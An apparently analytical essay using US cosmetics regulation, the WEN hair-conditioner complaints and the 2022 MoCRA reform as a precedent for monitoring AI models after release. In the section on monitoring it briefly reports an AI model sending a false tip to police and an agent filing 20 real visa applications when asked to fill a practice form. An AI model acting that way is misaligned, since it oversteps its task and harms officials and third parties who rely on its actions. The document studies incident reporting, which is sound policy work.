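# US cosmetics regulation as a precedent for monitoring AI models after release

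## Cosmetics and AI models: products sold in the US without prior approval

Companies in the United States can sell most cosmetics, such as shampoo and face cream, without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees food, medicines and cosmetics. The FDA has to find out which products are hurting people after they go on sale, and then get them off the market. Until 2022, companies did not have to tell the agency about injuries, and it could not order a recall. Congress changed both with the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act (MoCRA), which became law on 29 December 2022.

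Like cosmetics, AI models can be released to the American public without a general federal licence. Several recent laws and proposals rely instead on companies to report incidents and on officials to intervene after release.

Premarket approval is the permission a regulator must give before anyone may sell a product. Post-market monitoring means finding and acting on harm once a product is on sale or an AI model is in use. Drugs go through both, but cosmetics go through only monitoring, as AI models do for the most part. Cosmetics are worth examining because US regulators ran this system for them for more than eighty years before Congress substantially rewrote it.

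### The 1938 Act

Before 1938, only the states regulated cosmetics, under a collection of food and drug laws. That year Congress put cosmetics into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Cosmetics and Personal Care Products* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, attributes the change to several incidents in which cosmetics allegedly caused serious health problems, and to an industry worried that each state would write its own rules. The Act defines a cosmetic by its intended use, as roughly anything other than soap that people rub, pour, sprinkle or spray on the body to clean it or change how it looks.

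The Act prohibits selling "adulterated" or "misbranded" cosmetics across state lines, and nearly everything the FDA can do about a cosmetic depends on whether it fits one of those two categories.

Adulteration concerns what is in the product and how the company made it. A cosmetic is adulterated if it contains a poisonous or harmful substance that "may render it injurious to users" when they follow the label or use the product in the customary way. It is also adulterated if it contains filth or an unsafe color additive, if it was made in a factory dirty enough to contaminate it, or if its container could leach something harmful into it. Misbranding concerns the label and the package. A cosmetic is misbranded if its label is false or misleading, or if required information is missing or printed where nobody will read it, and a missing warning alone can be enough.

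These grounds are broad. Because the wording includes "may", the government can act against a product that could injure people before it does so. But in an explanation of its powers last updated in 2013, the FDA says it can act if it has "reliable information" that a cosmetic is adulterated or misbranded. The 1938 Act did little to help the FDA get that information.

If the FDA has evidence against a cosmetic, it can send the company a warning letter or stop imports at the border. For stronger measures, it goes through the Department of Justice to a federal court, which can order the goods seized or forbid the company to ship more. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. The FDA can inspect factories without notice and take samples, though no law sets a schedule for inspections. It can also ban or restrict an ingredient by regulation, as it did with methylene chloride, a solvent, after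 concluding that exposure might cause cancer.

Cosmetics generally need no approval before sale. The FDA's *Cosmetics Q&A* summarizes this as "FDA-regulated does not mean FDA-approved." Color additives are the main exception. Since 1960 the FDA has had to approve them before companies may use them, so the pigment in a lipstick needs approval although the lipstick does not. Each approval covers a particular use. Henna is approved as a hair dye but not for the skin, so a henna skin decoration is adulterated. Coal-tar hair dyes are exempt from approval, and a company may sell one that is known to injure some users as long as the label carries the caution that the statute prescribes.

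A company must still have grounds for believing its product is safe before selling it, a requirement regulators call safety substantiation. It may rely on existing toxicology data for the ingredients and add whatever further tests those data make necessary. If it lacks adequate evidence, an FDA regulation requires it to print a warning on the label: "The safety of this product has not been determined." Congress's auditors testified in 1978 that the FDA could not effectively enforce this rule, because it could neither make companies test their products nor make them hand over the results. The FDA therefore could not tell from outside which companies had safety evidence and which had none.

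For drugs, unlike cosmetics, the FDA decides what counts as safe before the first sale. The maker of a new drug must submit an application with reports of its studies, and may sell the drug only after the FDA finds it safe and effective. Most over-the-counter medicines instead conform to a monograph, which specifies the permitted active ingredients, doses and label claims. Drug makers must also register their factories, list their products and report adverse events. Whether a product is regulated as a drug or a cosmetic depends largely on what the seller claims it does. Suntan lotion and ordinary shampoo are cosmetics, while sunscreen and shampoo labeled as treating dandruff are drugs.

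### What the FDA lacked before 2022

Going without premarket approval was a choice about when the government should look at a product. The other gaps in the FDA's powers were of a different kind, because they weakened its ability to look at any time. Before MoCRA the agency had no power to require:

- registration, so it had no complete record of who was making cosmetics or where;
- product listing, so it did not know what was on the market or what the products contained;
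- injury reports, so a company could receive complaints from customers and keep them to itself;
- recalls, so it could ask a company to withdraw a dangerous product but could not order it to.

The FDA ran voluntary programs for registering factories and filing ingredients, and anyone could choose to report a bad reaction. In 2026, the agency's chief scientist, Kozlowski, wrote in *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health* that industry had reported only a fraction of the adverse events associated with its products because reporting was voluntary.

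The lack of a recall power is the most striking of the four gaps, since the FDA could already order recalls of food, infant formula, medical devices and tobacco products, but it was probably not the most damaging. The government could still ask a court to seize a harmful cosmetic, but it could not bring a case about injuries it had never heard of, caused by a product it did not know existed. *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)*, the FDA's summary of the reform, shows that Congress filled all four gaps, but Congress did not add premarket approval.

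### Releasing an AI model

The closest thing to a federal policy on releasing AI models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". (The term "frontier model" generally means one of the most capable general-purpose models.) Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft of the order.

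*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had described the plan in advance as an "FDA for AI", evidently with drugs in mind. But nothing in the final order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* gives the fuller wording, which covers the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. Because the government sees a model in advance only if the developer agrees, the plan is much more like the FDA's former voluntary register of cosmetics than its review of medicines, and it too can leave gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of such gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or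 if the review is too short to find the risks.

The clause limits what officials may build on the order, but it does not bind Congress and has not kept the executive branch from intervening against particular models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. These were demands on one company about named models. Other developers did not need permission before releasing theirs, so there was no general licence requirement.

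Much of the remaining enacted and proposed law concerns what happens after something goes wrong. California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Two US House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which also worried the cosmetics industry in the 1930s. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, about the closest AI policy comes to a recall order.

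Other measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large technology firms signed an accord in which the firms promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

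One proposal does address release. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that negotiators were still discussing the extent of the power. Even this would differ from drug approval if, as the reported terms suggest, a developer could release a model unless the government objected. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

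### The four parts of a monitoring system

If nobody checks a product beforehand, safety depends on a sequence of events after release. It has four parts, whether the product is a hair dye or a language model:

1. Someone notices the harm and connects it with the product.
2. Someone has a duty to report it, to a named authority and by a deadline.
3. A regulator can interpret the report, which means knowing what the product is, how many people use it and whether other reports resemble this one.
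4. A regulator can act, with both the legal power and the practical means to stop the harm.

The order matters because an agency can make little use of a recall power unless it receives injury reports and can interpret them.

A recent AI case suggests that noticing an incident can be difficult. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer's (2026) opinion piece, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police department learned of it in early October. The model was still in testing, so this was not strictly a failure of post-market monitoring, but the sequence is the same. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened that part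 of the delay.

A duty to report also needs a threshold, and one based on harm would miss close calls. In another episode that Hoefer recounts, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, but an engineer or an official would want to know about it. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that covers such events. It treats an agent's significant uninstructed actions as an incident if they compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it has a separate category for near misses. Candid reports are also hard to get, because a frank account of what failed and when the company knew would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as it would help safety researchers.

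A report of an adverse event does not prove that a cosmetic caused harm, because the law defines the term as any adverse health-related event associated with using a product, whether or not the product caused it. Ten reports of a rash are alarming if a thousand people use the cream, but may reflect only the usual rate of rashes if ten million do. A regulator that does not know the number of users cannot tell which is the case. The equivalent problem for AI agents is working out what the system did and why, which is presumably why the October guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct the agent's actions and look for the root cause.

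The 1938 Act covered the four parts unevenly. Congress gave the FDA a fair amount of power to act, but not the power to order recalls. It left reporting voluntary and gave the agency few of the facts needed to interpret the reports it received.

### Why cosmetics and not drugs

Writers on AI policy mostly draw precedents from drugs, medical devices and aviation, because these industries have serious hazards and long experience of investigating failures. Few have looked at cosmetics, so the comparison has to rely on the two bodies of law rather than on existing literature.

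The case for using cosmetics as a precedent is narrow and rests on licensing, since both cosmetics and AI models are sold in the US without prior approval. A new drug needs approval, an airliner needs certification before it carries passengers, and many medical devices need some form of clearance. Monitoring in those fields builds on the earlier review. When a doctor reports a bad reaction to a new medicine, the agency receiving the report has already read the trials, knows the ingredients and can compare the reaction with what the company told it to expect. In 2010, an agency receiving a report about a face cream might have had no record of the cream. A federal official who receives a report about an AI model today may have had 30 days' access to the model, with the developer's consent, or may never have seen it.

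Copying the reporting rules from drug regulation without the approval process would therefore leave out much of what makes the reports useful. Cosmetics regulators had no approval process, and their failures show what they needed in its place. The products themselves are much less alike. Unlike a jar of cream, an AI model can change after the customer starts using it, because the developer can alter it overnight on its own servers. The fact that both are sold without a licence also doesn't show that AI models should be. If monitoring alone served cosmetics users badly, that could equally be a reason to require a licence.

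## The WEN hair conditioner complaints, 2011 to 2016

WEN by Chaz Dean is a brand of hair products created by a Hollywood hairstylist and sold by Guthy-Renker, a large direct-marketing firm. Its best-known product is a cleansing conditioner. The FDA's *Hair Cleansing Products* explains that companies market these conditioners as an alternative to shampoo, free of detergents and foaming agents. Between 2011 and July 2016, the FDA received 127 reports of hair loss, breakage, itching or rash from users of WEN conditioners. The companies behind the brand had received more than 21,000 complaints. No law required them to report these complaints to the FDA, which learned of them when it inspected the companies' facilities.

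### How the complaints came to light

Customers had been saying since at least 2010 that WEN made their hair fall out, according to Snopes' *FDA Investigates Complaints About WEN Hair Care Products* (2016). The FDA received its first report in 2011, about a reaction the year before, and went on to receive an average of about two a month. The agency was not inclined to act until the number rose, according to *FDA Cosmetics Director*, an account in the trade newsletter The Rose Sheet of remarks by Linda Katz, the head of the FDA's cosmetics office. That is understandable, since people lose hair for many reasons and two reports a month about a popular product might mean nothing. But the 127 reports about WEN were the most the FDA had ever received about a hair cleansing product, so it can't have received many about the others either.

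In 2014 the FDA began inspecting the facilities where the companies made and distributed WEN, and it learned of the complaints during these inspections. In the FDA's *Using Adverse Event Reports to Monitor Cosmetic Safety*, Katz says that a few reports may lead officials to review the scientific literature, and that the next step is often an inspection. The FDA therefore probably discovered the complaints only because a few customers had thought to write to a federal agency.

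The complaints also came to light through a lawsuit. In July 2014 customers brought a class action against Guthy-Renker and Dean's company. EWG, a group that campaigns for stricter cosmetics law, reported in *WEN Hair Care Products Linked to Hair Loss* that documents from the case showed more than 17,000 complaints to Guthy-Renker. In March 2016 Congressman Frank Pallone cited the same figure when he wrote to Guthy-Renker and the FDA asking for an explanation, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Demands Answers on Persistent Safety Issues Associated with WEN Hair Care* (2016).

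Katz suggested that the FDA could have dealt with WEN sooner if companies had been required to report serious injuries, as Congress later mandated. This argument is convincing for the years before 2014. But the FDA did not issue its public alert until 19 July 2016, about two years after the inspections began, and a reporting requirement may not have shortened that delay. It is unclear how many complaints the inspectors saw at first. The Rose Sheet dates the discovery of all 21,000 to 2014, but Pallone was still citing 17,000 in 2016.

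### What the ratio of 1 to 165 measures

The companies held about 21,000 complaints, while 127 reports had reached the FDA, a ratio of roughly 165 to 1. Unhappy customers overwhelmingly complained to the firm that had sold them the conditioner, which might send an apology and coupons. Katz said that consumers generally report to the FDA only if a reaction seriously affects their health or they have spent a lot of money. An agency that relies on consumer reports will therefore miss most of the complaints that companies receive.

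The ratio does not measure how many people WEN injured or what share of injuries went unreported. The complaints ranged from an itchy scalp to bald patches, and a complaint does not establish that the product was to blame. Some customers may have written to both the company and the FDA, while others lost hair and told nobody. A spokeswoman for Chaz Dean disputed the total in GBH's *Problems After Using Hair Conditioner Prompt An FDA Warning* (2016), saying the company had not received that many complaints. The FDA's figure covers the company and Guthy-Renker together, so her statement and the figure could both be true if most of the complaints went to Guthy-Renker.

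The number of complaints per user is more informative. The Rose Sheet's *WEN Consumers To Begin Filing Claims Under Approved Class Settlement* put the number of people covered by the class action at up to 6 million. If that is roughly the number of users, about one in 290 complained. This is a small fraction, and some of 6 million people would lose hair over several years anyway, because of illness, medication, hormonal changes or stress. Cardno ChemRisk's *Survey of Constitutents In Consumer and Personal Care*, part of a safety assessment that Dean's company commissioned, likewise refers to allegations of hair loss in "a small percentage of consumers".

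But a small percentage of complaints does not show that the product was safe. Bruce Brod, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told GBH that most people tolerate the ingredients in hair products while a small subpopulation reacts to them. If one user in 300 had such a reaction, the conditioner would be a real hazard, and the companies would receive about as many complaints as they did. They would also receive that many if the conditioner were harmless but enough customers blamed it for hair they were losing anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know how often similar people lost hair without using WEN.

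The complaint counts for each variety are also hard to interpret without sales figures. Snopes reproduces FDA figures of 5,689 complaints about the Sweet Almond Mint conditioner, 2,537 about Lavender and 1,542 about Pomegranate. According to Cardno ChemRisk, these were the three best-selling varieties, so Sweet Almond Mint may have drawn the most complaints only because more people bought it.

### The FDA's options

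The FDA needed evidence of a harmful substance in WEN to have it seized as adulterated, but did not know what that substance might be. Citeline's *FDA Tests WEN Conditioner’s MI/MCI Content In Pursuit Of Hair-Loss Answers* reports that the agency measured two preservatives, methylisothiazolinone and methylchloroisothiazolinone, perhaps because some research connects contact dermatitis of the scalp with hair loss. Katz told GBH that investigators had no reason to suspect contamination with anything foreign, such as microbes.

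The FDA could not demand the companies' safety data or order a recall, so it had to rely on persuasion and publicity. It publicly asked the companies to "provide any data" that would help explain the hair loss, and WEN stayed on sale throughout.

In the July 2016 alert, the FDA advised anyone who had reacted to WEN to stop using it, see a doctor and report the reaction to the agency. It also asked doctors to tell their patients about the complaints and to submit their own reports. Katz said making concerns public can give a company an incentive to cooperate, and representatives of WEN and Guthy-Renker did meet the agency that autumn.

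### How the appeal changed the count

By 30 September 2016 the FDA had more than a thousand reports about WEN. By 15 November it had 1,386 (FDA, 2017). It received 1,259 of these in a little over four months, or nearly 300 a month, compared with an average of two a month before. The alert probably caused this increase, rather than the conditioner becoming 150 times more harmful that July. It told people where to write, and perhaps gave some of them the idea that WEN was responsible.

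If the alert mostly reached people who had already connected their hair loss with WEN, the new reports uncovered injuries, or at least suspicions, that the old system had missed. But Brod warned of a "suggestive herd effect", in which one person's complaint about an itchy scalp prompts the next person to notice an itch too. Such a report may be sincere and still mislead the agency.

The companies' own records show that customers had made at least 17,000 of those complaints before the FDA's alert, so the alert cannot have prompted them, and many customers were clearly dissatisfied already. These earlier complaints were not free of the influence of publicity, however, because claims about WEN had circulated for years. According to Snopes, 200 women in 40 states had joined the lawsuit by the end of 2015.

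Litigation can raise the number of reports in much the same way. The FDA received about 1,000 reports about talcum powder over a few years, which Katz attributed partly to class actions alleging a link with ovarian cancer. In 2014 the agency had refused a petition for a warning label because it found no such link in the literature. Partly because reports kept arriving, it reviewed the literature again and began its own laboratory research. It seems reasonable for reports that prove little individually to prompt a new investigation without determining its result.

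More reports did not necessarily provide better information. In July 2016 the FDA said that the complaints it had received directly did not contain enough information to show why people had reacted. Katz wanted people filing reports to include the product's batch and lot numbers, the patient's age and sex, and details of any treatment. A company that logs complaints as they arrive has a better chance of asking for the lot number before the customer throws the bottle away.

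### The 2017 analysis of FDA reports

In December 2016 the FDA published its database of adverse event reports for food, dietary supplements and cosmetics, previously available only through freedom of information requests. Three researchers at Northwestern University, Kwa, Welty and Xu (2017), analyzed the cosmetics reports from 2004 to 2016 in *Adverse Events Reported to the US Food and Drug Administration for Cosmetics*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine. They sorted the reports by type of product, counted those that described a serious outcome (serious injury, disability, a birth defect or death), and tested whether the share of serious reports was higher for some products than for cosmetics as a whole.

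The researchers found 5,144 reports in thirteen years, an average of 396 a year across all cosmetics sold in the United States. Hair care products accounted for 1,805 of them, skin care for 1,148 and tattoos for 388. The annual count was as low as 125 in 2007. It reached 706 in 2015 and 1,591 in 2016, an increase the researchers attribute largely to WEN.

The study does not show the "growing prevalence" of adverse events described in AJMC's *FDA Data Reveal Surge in Cosmetic-Related Adverse Health Events*, a summary for health professionals. Prevalence is the share of users who are affected, but the database contains only reports from people who wrote in, and the FDA had just asked a large group of users to do so. Xu told GBH that many of the 2016 complaints were a direct result of the FDA's appeal.

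The severity figures need similar care. On average, 35% of reports described a serious outcome. The table shows this average and the product types with significantly higher percentages.

| Type of product | Reports describing a serious outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 51.8% | 44.2–59.3% |
| Unclassified | 50.2% | 44.1–56.3% |
| Personal cleanliness | 47.1% | 41.2–53.2% |
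| Hair care | 43.9% | 41.7–46.2% |
| Hair coloring | 40.5% | 35.0–46.1% |

These percentages are shares of reports, so the first row does not show that half of all reactions to baby products are serious, or that baby products are the most dangerous cosmetics, because parents may not report mild rashes to the FDA. The confidence intervals account for statistical uncertainty in the percentages, but not for how people decide whether to report.

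Kwa and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The people who reported events judged the severity themselves, and nobody established whether the product had caused the event. The FDA had removed duplicates, but the data did not distinguish patients from health professionals or include information about other illnesses or other products in use. The totals are also uncertain. Katz gave 445 reports for 2014, close to the study's 436, but 2,085 for 2015 and 3,576 for 2016, more than twice the study's figures for those years. Neither publication explains the difference.

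The researchers concluded that the first step was broader reporting, especially by manufacturers. In an editorial in the same issue, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf and others went further and recommended borrowing from drug monitoring, where officials can search insurance claims and medical records for signs of harm. According to AJMC's summary of the editorial, the FDA was like police who need probable cause before they can investigate, and it had to get that cause from consumers who volunteered complaints. Insurance and medical records include people who never blamed a product for anything, so they can supply the comparison missing from the WEN complaints. But they would work less well for a conditioner than for a prescription drug, because a medical record is unlikely to note which conditioner a patient uses.

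### The denial, the settlement and the search for a cause

The companies always denied that WEN caused hair loss. In 2016 the brand said there was no scientific evidence for the claim and that people lose hair for many reasons unrelated to WEN. Guthy-Renker repeated in 2017 that there was "no credible evidence", but said it welcomed efforts to improve cosmetics safety. An outside dermatologist, Nicole Rogers of Tulane, told GBH in 2016 that she thought a link between the complaints and WEN unlikely.

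The lawsuit also ended without a court deciding whether the conditioner had made anyone's hair fall out. The companies agreed to a fund of $26.25 million without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement on 21 August 2017 in its *Order Granting Final Approval and Entering Final Judgment*. It covered people who had bought or used WEN in the United States between November 2007 and September 2016. Customers could claim a flat payment or, if they said WEN had injured them, up to $20,000, according to Truth in Advertising's *WEN Cleansing Conditioner*. The company also agreed to add a label warning telling people who reacted badly to stop using the conditioner and consult a doctor. Any money left over was to go to the American Academy of Dermatology for work on hair and scalp problems. Payments began in January 2018, after the last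 appeals ended, according to Cuneo Law, one of the firms representing the customers.

That August the FDA paid dermatologists at Columbia University to look for a cause. Their *Studies on Hair Loss (Alopecia) Associated with Use of Cosmetic Hair Products* (2022) describes two sets of experiments, one on mice and one on human cells. The researchers removed the hair from the mice's backs so that all the follicles would start growing hair again at the same time. They applied Sweet Almond Mint conditioner to one group of 16 mice, five days a week for up to 14 weeks, and plain water to another. Other groups received competing products or a baby shampoo.

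Mice treated with WEN began their second cycle of hair growth later than mice treated with water. Mice treated with a cleanser from another brand, DevaCurl, showed a similar delay in a separate experiment. WEN also increased the activity of mast cells, which are immune cells involved in allergic reactions. The researchers concluded that repeated use of hair products could disturb the growth cycle.

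The results from human cells were harder to reconcile with the complaints. WEN was the least toxic of the four products to cells from the base of the hair follicle. The concentration that halved the cells' viability was about four times as high for WEN as for the baby shampoo. But when the researchers tested ingredients separately, the two most toxic were the preservatives that the FDA had measured in 2016, and WEN contained both.

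Mice are also an imperfect stand-in for people. Their hair follicles grow in step and complete a cycle in about three weeks, while human follicles grow independently for years at a time and human skin is thicker. Only eight mice in each group remained for the final examination, and the report recommends larger studies. The FDA concluded that the work could not establish a firm connection between the products and hair loss. Columbia's report is dated September 2022, eleven years after the FDA received the first complaint.

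## The reporting, listing and record duties of the 2022 reform

In September 2022, the month in which Columbia dated its report on WEN, Congress passed up a chance to rewrite cosmetics law. The Senate had put MoCRA into a bill renewing the user fees that companies pay the FDA to review drugs and devices. The House version had no cosmetics provisions, and neither did the final law, signed on 30 September. MoCRA came back that December inside a government spending package, as van Laack (2022) recounts in *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 Passes!*

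### What each side wanted

Senator Patty Murray, who sponsored the bill with Richard Burr, traced the reform effort back to Ted Kennedy's time as chair of the Senate health committee. Susan Collins and Dianne Feinstein had introduced an earlier version in 2015. Collins' *Collins, Feinstein’s Personal Care Products Safety Act Signed into Law* lists the parts that became law, including injury reporting, registration and recalls.

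The industry did not fight most of these duties. According to HBW Insight's *PCPC ‘Cautiously Optimistic’ About Cosmetics Reform Bill Moving Through Senate*, its main trade association, the Personal Care Products Council, already favored mandatory registration, ingredient lists, reports of serious injuries and a recall power. The council's members make up about 90% of the US beauty industry. Its top priority was national uniformity, meaning that Congress would stop states from restricting an ingredient on health grounds once the FDA had reviewed it, or once an expert panel set up by the industry had found it safe and the FDA had not rejected the finding. Congress did not agree to this, or to the FDA program for reviewing ingredients that the council also wanted.

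The industry avoided paying for the new system. Earlier bills would have charged registration fees, but MoCRA relies on public money. It authorizes $14.2 million for 2023, rising to $41.89 million a year from 2025 to 2027. The Congressional Research Service quotes the wording as "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress still has to provide the money in its spending bills.

Consumer groups also got much of what they had asked for. Breast Cancer Prevention Partners (2023), which runs the Campaign for Safe Cosmetics, had campaigned for reporting, registration and recalls since 2004. It welcomed all three, but called the act's safety standard "dangerously weak" and objected to its limits on state law. EWG (2022) had welcomed the Senate bill but said more was needed on chemical safety. Both sides could accept better monitoring, but they disagreed about which ingredients companies should be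 allowed to use and who should decide. MoCRA mostly did not resolve that dispute.

### What a company must report

The reporting duty falls on the "responsible person", meaning the manufacturer, packer or distributor whose name is on the label. The U.S. Code's *Title 21*, which now contains MoCRA's main provisions, requires this company to send the FDA any report it receives of a serious adverse event associated with the use of its product in the United States. The company must do this within 15 business days of receiving the report and include a copy of the product's label. If it receives new and material medical information about the case within a year of that first submission, it has 15 business days to send that too.

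An adverse event is serious if it results in any of the following:

- death;
- a life-threatening experience;
- admission to hospital as an inpatient;
- a disability or incapacity that is persistent or significant;
- a birth defect or other congenital anomaly;
- an infection;
- significant disfigurement, which includes significant hair loss, second- or third-degree burns, serious and persistent rashes, and any persistent or significant change in appearance.

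An event also counts as serious if, in reasonable medical judgment, the user needed medical or surgical treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Disfigurement counts only if the product was not meant to cause it and the user was using the product in a customary or usual way, so a company does not have to report the hair loss that a hair remover is meant to cause.

The items on this list set different thresholds. A rash must be both serious and persistent, but "infection" has no qualifier, so on a plain reading a company must report even a mild one. The act does not define "significant" hair loss, which leaves the company to decide how much qualifies. Still, because hair loss is on the list, a company in Guthy-Renker's position can't argue that it is upsetting but could never be a serious injury.

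The FDA could enforce the reporting duty from 29 December 2023. The FDA (2023) told companies to fill in MedWatch Form 3500A, its existing form for mandatory safety reports, and to email or post it with supporting material such as scans of the label and photographs of the injury. Companies can now also file electronically.

### A hair-loss complaint under the new rules

Suppose a customer emails a conditioner company on Monday 4 March 2024. She has used the product for three weeks, her hair is coming out in clumps, and she has a bald patch the size of a coin.

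The company first has to decide whether this is an adverse event. It is, because the definition does not require that the product caused it. The company may suspect stress or a thyroid problem, but that is no reason to withhold the report. Next it has to decide whether the event is serious. A bald patch is very likely "significant hair loss", which is not an intended effect of conditioner, and she was using the product in the usual way. The company therefore has until Monday 25 March to send the FDA her report and the label.

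In October she sends the company a letter from a dermatologist, who has found scarring and thinks the hair will not grow back. The company must forward the letter because it contains new and material medical information and arrived within the year. If it arrived in May 2025, the company would have to keep it on file but would not have to forward it.

Most complaints are less clear than this one. If another customer writes that her scalp itched for two days, the company treats this as an adverse event but not a serious one, so it keeps a record and sends no report to the FDA. A third customer says that she finds more hair than usual in the shower drain. The company could reasonably call this hair loss significant or insignificant, and it has an obvious interest in calling it insignificant.

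No one can say how many of the 21,000 WEN complaints would have met the definition. But if only one in ten had, the companies would have had to send the FDA about 2,100 reports, more than sixteen times the 127 it had received by July 2016. The FDA would also have received each report within weeks, with the product label attached.

The duty covers only reports that the company receives. If a customer loses hair and tells nobody, or tells only her hairdresser, no company has a report to send. A shop that sells the conditioner has no duty to report unless its name is on the label as the distributor. The act also does not require companies to look for injuries, for example by reading online reviews or surveying customers.

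Congress tried to make complaining easier by requiring every label to carry a US address, a US phone number or electronic contact details, such as a website, through which the company can receive reports of adverse events. A cosmetic whose label lacks this information is misbranded under the U.S. Code. The rule took effect on 29 December 2024, a year after companies had to start reporting serious adverse events to the FDA. It probably directs even more complaints to companies, but this matters less than it used to because companies must now pass on the serious ones.

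### Complaint files and admissions of fault

A company must keep records of every adverse event reported to it, serious or not, for six years. Small firms need only keep them for three years, unless they make certain higher-risk products. FDA inspectors are entitled to see these records during an inspection.

In draft guidance issued that January, the FDA (2026) explained that the relevant records include the company's correspondence with the people who reported the event, its reports to the FDA, and its own record of whether it judged the event serious. This last record is the main check on the company's discretion, but it works only if an inspector visits. An inspector who finds several hundred complaints about bald patches marked "non-serious" can ask the company to explain.

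The law prohibits failing to keep the records, failing to report and refusing to show the records to inspectors. The government can ask a federal court for an injunction or bring a criminal prosecution. The remedy is quicker for imported products, which the FDA must turn away at the border if it has credible evidence that the responsible person has broken the reporting rules.

Congress also tried to give companies less reason to stay silent. Under the U.S. Code, submitting a report is not an admission that the product caused or contributed to the event. The company may attach a statement denying any such admission, and the FDA must include that statement if it releases the report to the public. This would have let Guthy-Renker report the WEN complaints and still deny that the conditioner was to blame.

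This protection is fairly modest. It keeps a report from counting as an admission, but a customer can still sue over the injury. It also does not shield the company from bad publicity, and a company may fear headlines about thousands of hair-loss reports more than any single lawsuit. A legal duty with penalties is probably a stronger reason to report than this protection is.

### Registration and listing

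MoCRA also replaced the FDA's voluntary register with two compulsory ones, covering factories and products.

Anyone who owns or operates a facility that makes or processes cosmetics for the US market must register it, even if it is abroad. Existing facilities had a year to register, and a new one has at least 60 days from starting production. The owner or operator must renew the registration every two years and report changes within 60 days. The registration lists the facility's address, the brand names made there, the types of product, and the responsible person for each product. Salons, shops and businesses that only label, package, store or distribute cosmetics do not have to register, but businesses that fill the containers do.

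The responsible person must list each product with the FDA within 120 days of first marketing it and update the listing every year. The listing includes the product's name as it appears on the label, its category, its ingredients and the facilities where it is made. If two brands from the same factory cause infections, FDA officials can now look up the connection.

The 120 days run from the start of sales, so a company could launch a face cream, sell it for three months and discontinue it before the listing was due. The label enclosed with each injury report partly makes up for this, since it gives officials the product's name and ingredients even if they have no listing for it.

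One listing can also cover several products if their formulas differ only in color, fragrance, flavor or quantity. Writing on behalf of the Campaign for Safe Cosmetics, Nudelman (2023) criticizes this in *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MOCRA) Section-by-Section Analysis*, arguing that differences in fragrance can have major effects on health. She has a point, because by her figures fragrance allergens cause half of all cases of contact dermatitis in the United States. If WEN's Lavender and Pomegranate conditioners differed only in fragrance, one listing could cover both, even though an investigator might want to compare their fragrances.

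The act does not clearly require companies to disclose the ingredients of their fragrances to the FDA, though Nudelman also credits it with making them do so for the first time. A listing must include "any fragrances", but it identifies ingredients by the names that the labeling regulation requires, and that regulation has long allowed a label to say simply "fragrance". A separate provision lets the FDA demand the ingredients of a particular fragrance, within 30 days, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that they contributed to a serious adverse event. Congress would hardly have needed that provision if every listing already included those ingredients, so the FDA may have to wait until someone is hurt to get them.

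Neither register records sales, so the FDA still does not routinely learn how many people use a product.

### Evidence of safety

Before MoCRA, a company without adequate evidence that its product was safe had to print a warning on the label. Now such a product counts as adulterated, and selling it is illegal.

The act defines adequate substantiation as tests, studies, research, analyses or other evidence that qualified experts would consider enough to support "a reasonable certainty that a cosmetic product is safe". A product is safe if it does not injure people who follow the label or use it in a customary way. Minor and transient reactions in some users do not by themselves make it unsafe. When judging safety, the FDA may consider a user's cumulative exposure to an ingredient, for instance from several products that contain it. Coal-tar hair dyes remain exempt if they carry the required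 caution, though their makers must keep whatever safety records they have.

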